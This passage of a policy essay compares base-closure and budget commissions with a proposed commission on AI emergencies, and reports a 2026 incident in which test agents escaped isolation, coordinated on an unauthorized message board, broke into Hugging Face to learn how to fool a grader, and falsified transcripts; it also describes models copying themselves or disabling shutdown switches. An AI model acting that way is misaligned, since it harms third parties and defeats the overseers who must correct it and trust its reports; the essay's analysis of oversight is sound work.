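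Senators began protecting programs before any commission existed. Just before the main vote, they voted 97 to 0 for an amendment by Baucus on Social Security. It barred any commission's fast-track bill from changing the program's benefits or taxes unless 60 senators waived the ban. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because Conrad and Gregg, whose own plan already needed 60 votes, gave up little by supporting the amendment. But Baucus said he would also have liked to shield veterans, farmers and Medicaid patients. The all-or-nothing rule encourages this, because nobody can amend the commission's list, so anyone who expects to be on it has to win an exemption before the commission starts work.

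The amendment then failed, with 53 votes in favor and 46 against. The Star Tribune's *Conrad's fiscal task force dies in Senate* (2010) reported that 37 Democrats and 16 Republicans voted for it, while 23 from each party voted against it. One supporter, Mark Begich of Alaska, complained that six Republicans had withdrawn their support the previous Friday. Even with all six, the amendment would have had at most 59 votes.

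A majority of 53 senators voted for the task force, which suggests some agreement to build on, but that count probably overstates support for the procedure itself. John Kerry of Massachusetts voted yes but said Congress should be able to amend the recommendations. Arlen Specter, who had fought the closure of the Philadelphia shipyard, voted no, objecting to the delegation of Congress's core responsibilities for Social Security, Medicare and revenue.

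### Would a closer copy work?

Brito thinks it would, if it covered much less. He starts from a bill that Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas had introduced, in various versions, in five Congresses. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would list federal programs that were inefficient, duplicative or wasteful, and Congress would have to vote for the list before it took effect. Brito would instead let the list take effect after 45 days unless Congress rejected all of it. He would also leave out defense and entitlements. Because a program lacks the clear physical boundaries of a base, he would define each one as narrowly as possible.

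There is some evidence that federal programs pose the same collective dilemma as bases. When President Obama's first budget proposed cutting $17 billion from 121 programs, Democrats in Congress defended the ones they cared about. Feinstein, who was interested in a commission, still promised to fight for a $400 million program that paid states for jailing illegal immigrants. Representative Maurice Hinchey wanted the White House to accept a new presidential helicopter that Obama had said he did not need, because the work supported 800 jobs in Hinchey's district. A commission could probably handle the helicopter much as it handled a base.

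The jail payments are a harder case, and Robyn has the better argument about them. She says that the players in a budget fight do not agree that less spending is desirable, and that local politics is only one obstacle, since cuts also threaten the missions of federal agencies and the interests of groups that span districts. A senator may defend the jail payments to protect her state's budget, but she may also believe that the federal government should pay for the effects of its immigration policy. Brito hopes that a commission could rely on the performance data that a 1993 law requires agencies to collect. Those data can show whether a program meets its goals, but not whether the goals are worth the money.

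Brito's plan would also leave most of the deficit untouched. He excludes entitlements partly because they are popular with voters. He cites a 1995 survey in which 79 percent of Americans favored a balanced-budget amendment, but only 36 percent did when the question mentioned cuts to Social Security. Without entitlements, the commission would cover 17 percent of the budget by his figures. In 2010 that share would have been roughly $630 billion of about $3.7 trillion in federal spending, and the deficit was $1.35 trillion. Abolishing every program the commission could review would have closed less than half of the deficit, and cutting those programs by a tenth would have closed about 5 percent. Brito admits that his commission is no silver bullet. It might well remove some waste, but Conrad and Gregg were trying to reduce the deficit.

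Mayer's case against copying the procedure relies on the Gramm-Rudman laws of the 1980s, which imposed automatic spending cuts whenever Congress missed its deficit targets. When the cuts came due, Congress first postponed the targets, then stopped counting some programs, and finally raised the targets. Gramm-Rudman had no commission to choose among programs, so it is not a fair test of Brito's design. But it does show that an automatic rule lasts only as long as a majority is willing to accept its results.

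Events after the Senate vote are a better test of whether the design or the disagreement was to blame. In *Senator Gregg* (2010), a Senate Budget Committee press release issued the day of the vote, Gregg insisted that only a task force created by statute could guarantee a vote in Congress. Obama created a commission by executive order anyway, about three weeks later. It became known as Simpson-Bowles, after its chairs, and 12 of its 18 members were legislators. Its plan would have cut deficits by $4 trillion through 2020, but it won only 11 of the 14 votes it needed. Butler and Higashi (2018), in *Redesigning the Budget Process*, explain that Democrats would not accept entitlement cuts and Republicans would not accept tax increases. The 2011 "supercommittee" of 12 legislators could not agree on a plan either.

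Silent approval could not have saved Simpson-Bowles, because the commission never sent Congress a plan. Brito could reply that a panel of outsiders might have agreed on one, though Andy Stern, a former union president who held no seat in Congress, also voted against the plan. A lower threshold would have helped, since a majority of the commission, 11 of 18 members, supported the plan. But Butler and Higashi think the high threshold was necessary to win support for creating the commission.

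In 1983, when Social Security was about six months from running out of money, Congress passed a rescue by 282 to 148 in the House and 88 to 9 in the Senate. Senators in 2010 often credited Alan Greenspan's commission for this success. Mayer says that the commission deadlocked, and that White House officials, congressional leaders and a few commission members worked out the deal separately. Butler and Higashi give the commission more credit, but also stress the deadline and the support of both parties' leaders. On either account, Congress passed painful changes without silent approval because its leaders had agreed on what to do.

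### The Medicare payment board

In 2010 Congress agreed in advance to let a commission's work on Medicare become law by default. Mayer had argued in 1999 that Congress would not do this for such broad questions. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, with seats for 15 health care experts whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm.

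Each year, Medicare's actuaries would check the growth in Medicare spending against limits set by law. The board was to act only if growth exceeded those limits. It would then have to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress blocked them. Congress could also substitute its own changes if they saved as much and the president approved.

| | Base closure (1990 act) | Conrad-Gregg task force | Medicare payment board |
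|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 outsiders | 16 legislators and 2 executive officials | 15 health care experts |
| What they could change | Which bases closed or realigned | Any federal spending or revenue | What Medicare paid for care |
| If Congress did nothing | The list took effect | The plan died | The proposal took effect |
| What Congress could do instead | Reject the whole list | Reject the whole plan | Block the proposal, or substitute equal savings |

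The board therefore had the independent experts and the silent approval that Brito found missing from Conrad-Gregg. It also had a narrow task, because the Democrats who wrote the law worried about letting a commission change such a sensitive program. They barred the board from reducing benefits, raising premiums, charging patients more or proposing taxes, so it could save money only by changing what Medicare paid medical providers. Butler and Higashi call the result a very blunt instrument.

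The restrictions protected patients, but they also meant that the health care industry would bear the cost. Doctors, hospitals and drug makers knew this without waiting for a proposal, and their associations pressed for repeal. If a proposal had ever come, the right to substitute equal savings would also have given each group a reason to lobby for shifting the cuts onto another.

No proposal ever came, because Medicare spending stayed below the limits for as long as the board existed. No president nominated anyone to its 15 seats either, probably because a nomination would have started a fight in the Senate over a position that involved no work while spending was below the limits.

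### Why Congress repealed the board

The board did nothing because its trigger was never met. That doesn't explain why Congress abolished a board that was harming no one, but inactivity did leave it with few defenders. Within about a year of each base-closure law, members of Congress could point to a list of closures and a forecast of savings. The payment board had no savings to show, and its early supporters lost interest as Medicare's finances improved.

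The payment board's default also had to survive much longer than a base-closure list, which only had to get through its 45-day window. The default had to last through successive elections until it was needed, and any Congress could repeal it by ordinary law. The House was hostile from early on, and in three successive Congresses it adopted resolutions removing the fast-track procedures for considering a board proposal. A House resolution could not cancel the default, because it was set by statute, but in 2018 Congress and the president repealed it in a budget act.

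Disagreement about the goal probably hurt the board most. The two parties were fighting over the Affordable Care Act as a whole, and some opponents called the board a "death panel", although the law forbade it to cut benefits. Butler and Higashi add that even supporters of the act disagreed about enforcing a long-term limit on Medicare spending. Distance from the decision had protected members of Congress in base closure, but in Medicare, opponents attacked the board over the idea that unelected officials would decide something so personal.

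It is harder to say how much the industry contributed to the repeal, because its lobbying and the dispute over the goal both gave many members a reason to vote for it. Towns with bases were well organized too, as the southern California campaign of 1995 showed, but they faced a majority that wanted closures, while the industry faced no majority that supported the payment board. Whether lobbyists could have stopped a proposal from taking effect is unknown, because the board never made one.

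### Disputed goals and nationwide losers

In both cases the goal was disputed and the groups that stood to lose were organized, so we cannot separate the effects of these two conditions. The cases still give some idea of what to expect where either condition is present.

If legislators dispute the goal, they will probably refuse to create the commission, or will limit it with so many thresholds and exemptions that it can do very little. If one party has the votes to create it anyway, the other will try to abolish it, and a rule that the commission's proposals take effect unless legislators object does not protect the commission itself from repeal. The risk of repeal is greatest for a standing body that waits for a trigger, as a commission on AI emergencies might, because its opponents can act at any time while its supporters have no results to point to.

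When the groups that stand to lose are organized nationwide and know who they are, they will do most of their lobbying before the commission exists. They will try to defeat the law that creates it or to get themselves exempted, and they can find allies in every state. Rules that forbid Congress to amend the final list do not prevent this. Frontier developers would be in the same position as the hospitals, because a law that let a commission halt large training runs would identify them almost as clearly as a list would.

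The procedure may still work on part of a disputed subject, if legislators can find a part they agree on. Brito was looking for one in the federal budget, and wasteful programs with only local defenders may qualify. But the commission must then leave out whatever people disagree about most, which for the deficit was most of the money.

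## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the question of trusted experts

The base-closure commissions got their data from the Pentagon, but Congress's auditor reviewed the results, and from late 1991 the Pentagon also had to certify the data. A commission on AI emergencies would get most of its evidence from the companies it might shut down. An incident in July 2026 tested how that could work. AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by acting on a computer. Outside experts investigated within weeks and learned a great deal, but they worked at OpenAI's invitation.

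### Who found out, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, and it intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways to message each other and get online, and by July 13 they had broken into Hugging Face's systems and taken some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed this.

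Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the AI agents on July 13, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, and by then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21. The incident prompted the AI Kill Switch Act.

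OpenAI had missed earlier clues. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, but the leaders in charge did not understand that agents had been using it to communicate, and the tests soon resumed. Outside evaluators could not have caught this by testing finished models, which until recently was how they usually worked. The main model involved was never meant for release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the trouble arose much earlier in development.

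On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, about six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. That report drew on METR's work, but METR did not see it in advance or check its claims.

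More cases then came out every week or two. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the suit goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and sworn testimony, which METR could not do. But litigation is far too slow to guide emergency decisions.

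### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

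The investigators also checked whether they had the right data. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This audit was much like the sample checks that experts ran for the 1988 base-closure commission.

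Other problems had no equivalent in base closure. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every falsification METR found was an obvious small-scale test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

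The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These questions did not cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how the behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. Anyone deciding whether to shut down a model or halt training would want to know these things. METR could not run its own tests on the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

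OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. According to a footnote, the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. GAO did not have this worry when it criticized the Navy's records in 1991, because federal law entitled it to see agencies' records even if the agencies disliked its previous report.

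### What the agents wanted

OpenAI and METR agree on the main events but have described the agents' motives differently. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Many of them were stuck on tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but believed the grader would check how they had done so. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

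By August 26, OpenAI's and METR's accounts were closer. OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver, but it also described agents whose beliefs about the grader led them to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer. METR's explanation fits those agents better, since they no longer needed to steal the answer.

The right response depends on the agents' motive. If they broke in only to get answers, a developer could largely prevent a repeat by keeping the answers out of reach. If they attacked another company to learn how to deceive a grader, agents may also try to deceive the graders of other tests, including the tests a commission would rely on.

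OpenAI is still the main source on what caused the behavior in training. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then rewarded them. It also believes that agents learned to communicate without permission partly because it had trained them to work in teams. These explanations are plausible, but METR could not test them under its agreed scope.

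### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House accord, which promises outside auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Dmytro Sizov (2026) described the terms in some detail for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

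OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of what OpenAI allows. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
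|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic cannot veto a report | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
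| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether it considers a redaction justified | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because an internal model drove the July attack. If Transluce found signs of similar behavior in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get an unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

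OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

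Publication may also take a while. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public. This is sensible for a security flaw, since attackers could exploit it before it is fixed. In an emergency, though, a commission would need to see the finding at once, even if the public had to wait.

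Anthropic's terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could still veto that review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. The better terms do not cover everything METR publishes. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

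### What government testers can do

The US government has its own testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In June 2025, the department gave the center its current name and told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These agreements do not give CAISI the power to force a company to hand over a model or its records. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that the center would get a new director, Chris Fall, in an issue headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

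CAISI would also have a conflict of interest in some cases. If a commission reviewed an order like the one the Commerce Department issued on June 12, CAISI's experts would be judging their own department. A cap on borrowed staff, like the one the 1990 act placed on Pentagon employees, would reduce the problem.

Britain's equivalent, the UK AI Security Institute, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and also depended on developers to give it models before release. The institute uses simulated computer networks to measure how well models carry out long attacks, and OpenAI cited its results for GPT-5.6 Sol when it first explained the July break-in. The institute has also published a report on unauthorized behavior by agents during cyber testing. METR cites that report as a sign that other companies' agents improvise message boards too. A US commission could use this work but could not tell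 a British agency what to investigate next.

### Is a trusted staff forming?

There is a good case that it is. With OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigators gave a more convincing account of the agents' motives than OpenAI first had. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Evaluators who only wanted to please the company would probably have left that out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

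Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

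Experts' social ties to AI companies are a problem, but a commission could manage them. People who understand frontier models have often worked with or near the companies that build them, just as people who understood bases had often served in the armed forces. Congress limited how many of the 1988 commission's professional staff could have come recently from the Pentagon. But no staffing rule can solve the problem of authority. As long as a company can end an evaluator's access, the evaluator has a reason to be careful about what it writes, as METR's footnote shows.

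OpenAI's pilot also shows how easily a company can deliver less than it voluntarily promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and considers the chosen organizations credible, but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

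Even if evaluators had every document, they would still have trouble measuring the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report test scores, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, though she was writing in a personal capacity. The base-closure auditors had an easier job because everyone agreed on what floor space was, so they could correct a double-counted building.

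The condition of trusted experts and checked data holds fairly well for working out what happened in an incident, if the company cooperates, but much less well for predicting what a model will do next. An emergency order often depends on that prediction.

### What a commission would need

An AI commission would need the legal power to demand records, question employees without the company's permission, and order a company to preserve a model so that investigators can test it. OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and METR saw no sign to the contrary. Congress could require companies to certify the data they supply, as it required of the Pentagon after the 1991 round, and penalize false certifications.

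Some commissioners and staff would need security clearances. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. That is a fair reason to withhold information from the public, but a poor one to withhold it from a commission that can keep it confidential. The 1990 act let the base-closure commission meet in private when it discussed classified information.

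The commission would also need its own computing power. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days, and its work went faster once OpenAI agreed to raise its usage limits. The Decoder reported that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. At the same daily rate, three months of analysis would cost about $6 million. A commission that paid for this itself could choose another developer's model, to avoid relying on one involved in the incident.

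The commission's money should come from neither the companies nor the agency whose orders it reviews. METR and Transluce accept no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, but both depend on it for computing. Congress could fund the commission directly, outside the budgets of the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Ideally, it would provide several years' money at once, because a commission that has not yet faced an emergency could lose its supporters, as the Medicare payment board did.

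## The AI Emergency Button Act and the dispute over the threat

Members of Congress would have to agree on the purpose of a commission on AI emergencies before funding one. In base closure, nearly everyone agreed that surplus bases should close. A rough test of agreement on AI came on September 16, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when a senator asked his colleagues to pass one of the mildest emergency measures proposed and a single objection blocked it.

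### One senator objects

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way for people to shut it down. The companies, not the government, would have controlled the switch. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy considered a broader AI law impossible before the November elections, and probably in the weeks after them too. He asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

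Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he warned that such an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their analysis of prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks) and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could delay action further. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor.

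A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent but could not defeat a base-closure list, although both procedures let a measure through if everyone stays quiet. The episode therefore shows that Paul was opposed, but it is very little evidence of what other senators thought. Kennedy gave somewhat better evidence when he told Fox News that he saw no appetite among Republican senators to do anything about AI. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans did, but that both parties were divided internally.

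Some of the reluctance had nothing to do with AI. The day before Kennedy's request, members of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no AI bill to move, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said Congress had not yet finished a budget. Mark Warner of Virginia said Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment", and the Hugging Face break-in had apparently not prompted it to act. A crowded calendar is easier to solve than a disputed goal. The base-closure procedure might help with the calendar, because a commission's list can take effect without floor time, but Congress would still have to find time to create the commission.

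### Four proposals for action

The senators who wanted to act disagreed about what to do. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had been working on a bill since 2025, when PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025) described their plan for a federal program to evaluate AI risks. Another group of senators was negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence outright.

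| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would decide whether to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Build a shutdown mechanism into advanced models they sell | The company |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying a model | The Energy Department would evaluate; the law would bar deployment without compliance |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Meet a duty of care | The federal government could block unsafe models |
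| Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced development, and never build superintelligence | A new cabinet-level agency |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would mainly gather information. According to the text on congress.wiki, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, and developers would have to supply details such as a model's training and design. A developer that refused, or that deployed a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. The program could therefore obtain the records that METR could only ask OpenAI to share.

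The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further. The new agency would monitor frontier models throughout development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violated the ban on superintelligence could spend up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. "Broad" and "easily" are open to interpretation, and some people would say that the best current models already qualify. Whoever interpreted those words would therefore decide whether the ban covered existing products or only future technology.

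These differences are not quite as bad as those over the deficit in 2010, because the milder measures are compatible. A developer could install a shutdown mechanism, submit to an evaluation and meet a duty of care all at once, so a majority might support the weakest measures. The stronger bills are less compatible. A senator who likes Kennedy's bill because it leaves companies in control would not want a federal agency with the power to destroy models, and a supporter of strict state rules might not give them up for a federal duty of care.

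The two sides also disagree about what to do while experts remain divided. Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before it imposed requirements. The official summary of Sanders' data-center moratorium, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developing it would be safe. If the scientific dispute never ended, Paul's rule would prevent regulation indefinitely, while Hinton and Bengio's would make the ban permanent. A commission's default would have to favor one side, so they would fight over it when Congress wrote the law.

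### What voters have agreed to

Voters are more united than senators, at least on general questions. The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 that most Americans in a poll saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, though people can see a risk and still think it is tiny. After the November elections, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that 81 percent of voters in the group's own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as calling the election result a rejection of Big Tech. But hardly any candidate would claim to oppose safety, and voters had many other reasons to give Democrats both chambers.

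In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) reports that 80 percent chose the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, while 9 percent chose speed. Concern about AI was also similar across parties. In the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), about half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use.

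The parties' voters do not want opposite things, which is a better start than the deficit commissions had. But support for "rules" may fall once people learn what they would give up, as support for a balanced-budget amendment did when the poll question mentioned Social Security. Support might fall in a similar way if the question mentioned losing a popular AI assistant for a month, or a halt that let Chinese developers catch up.

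### Whether the danger is real

Arguments about AI emergency measures often mix three questions: whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how soon it could, and whether a shutdown rule would help. People who agree on one often disagree on another.

Many of the people most worried about catastrophe work at the AI companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Giella reports. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text by the advocacy group ControlAI, cites a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who were concerned that AI is developing faster than people's ability to understand, oversee or control it. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of both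 companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

Employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so their fears deserve weight. But people who sign letters or talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the letter's signatories agreed about the pace of development, not the chance of extinction. The largest survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), avoids some of this bias. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median rose to 10 percent when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI. The answers date from late 2023, and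 opinions may have changed a great deal since.

One senator could reasonably call a 5 or 10 percent risk of extinction intolerable, and another could point out that the typical expert still thinks extinction is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, found that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. It concluded in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, that AI systems could not yet cause a severe loss of control, in which people have no clear way to regain it, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

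The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known skeptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They accept that AI will cause accidents and that people will misuse it, but regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative. They would rather make society resilient to failures than impose drastic restrictions to prevent a danger that may not exist.

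Slow adoption would limit the damage from many kinds of failure. It would help less with failures inside an AI company, where a model can do damage before anyone adopts it. The July agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered quickly, though, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want.

### How soon

Some people who accept that AI could be catastrophic think there is plenty of time. Coxon's warning implies that about four years remain, while Narayanan and Kapoor write of decades. The timing affects whether Paul's study committee was a sensible offer. Congress loses little by studying the danger for two years if it is 20 years away, but two years is about half of the time left if it could arrive by 2030.

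Researchers' forecasts are unstable. In 2022, respondents to an earlier version of Grace's survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, respondents gave 2047. A law written around a particular date could therefore be badly outdated before it took effect.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has objected to the kill-switch debate largely because of its timing. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down. This is only partly right about July, when the agents did get into other people's computers but people could still stop them. Gates still supports regulation and wants mandatory monitoring. That would have been more useful than a switch in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not realize what they were doing.

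### Whether a shutdown rule would help

People who are very worried about AI may still think a shutdown rule is useless. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no emergency off button exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many computers, and researchers do not know whether people could stop one that was designed to evade them. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* lists three ways a model could resist shutdown: copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives, or disabling the switch. Developers have already caught models trying all three.

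A switch could still be worth having for less capable systems, and for the accidents that Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to handle. But a critic quoted by Computer Weekly warned that criminals might steal the switch, fake an order to use it or hold it for ransom, and that a false alarm could shut down something critical. These objections concerned the House's AI Kill Switch Act, but they also apply to Kennedy's bill. DW pointed out that a kill switch depends on the cooperation of companies that want to make a profit. Kennedy's bill depended on that cooperation even more, because it left the decision to the company.

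Kennedy's bill also might not have covered the July attack that had alarmed Congress. He described it as a rule for companies that sell advanced models, but the main model in the attack was never meant for release. A rule that applied from the start of training would have covered that model. It would also have regulated much more of the companies' research, and Paul already considered Kennedy's narrower rule too broad.

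### What a commission could settle

A commission would probably not get people to agree on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, discussed the question for eight weeks. Neither group moved much toward the other. At the end, the median concerned participant still gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12 percent.

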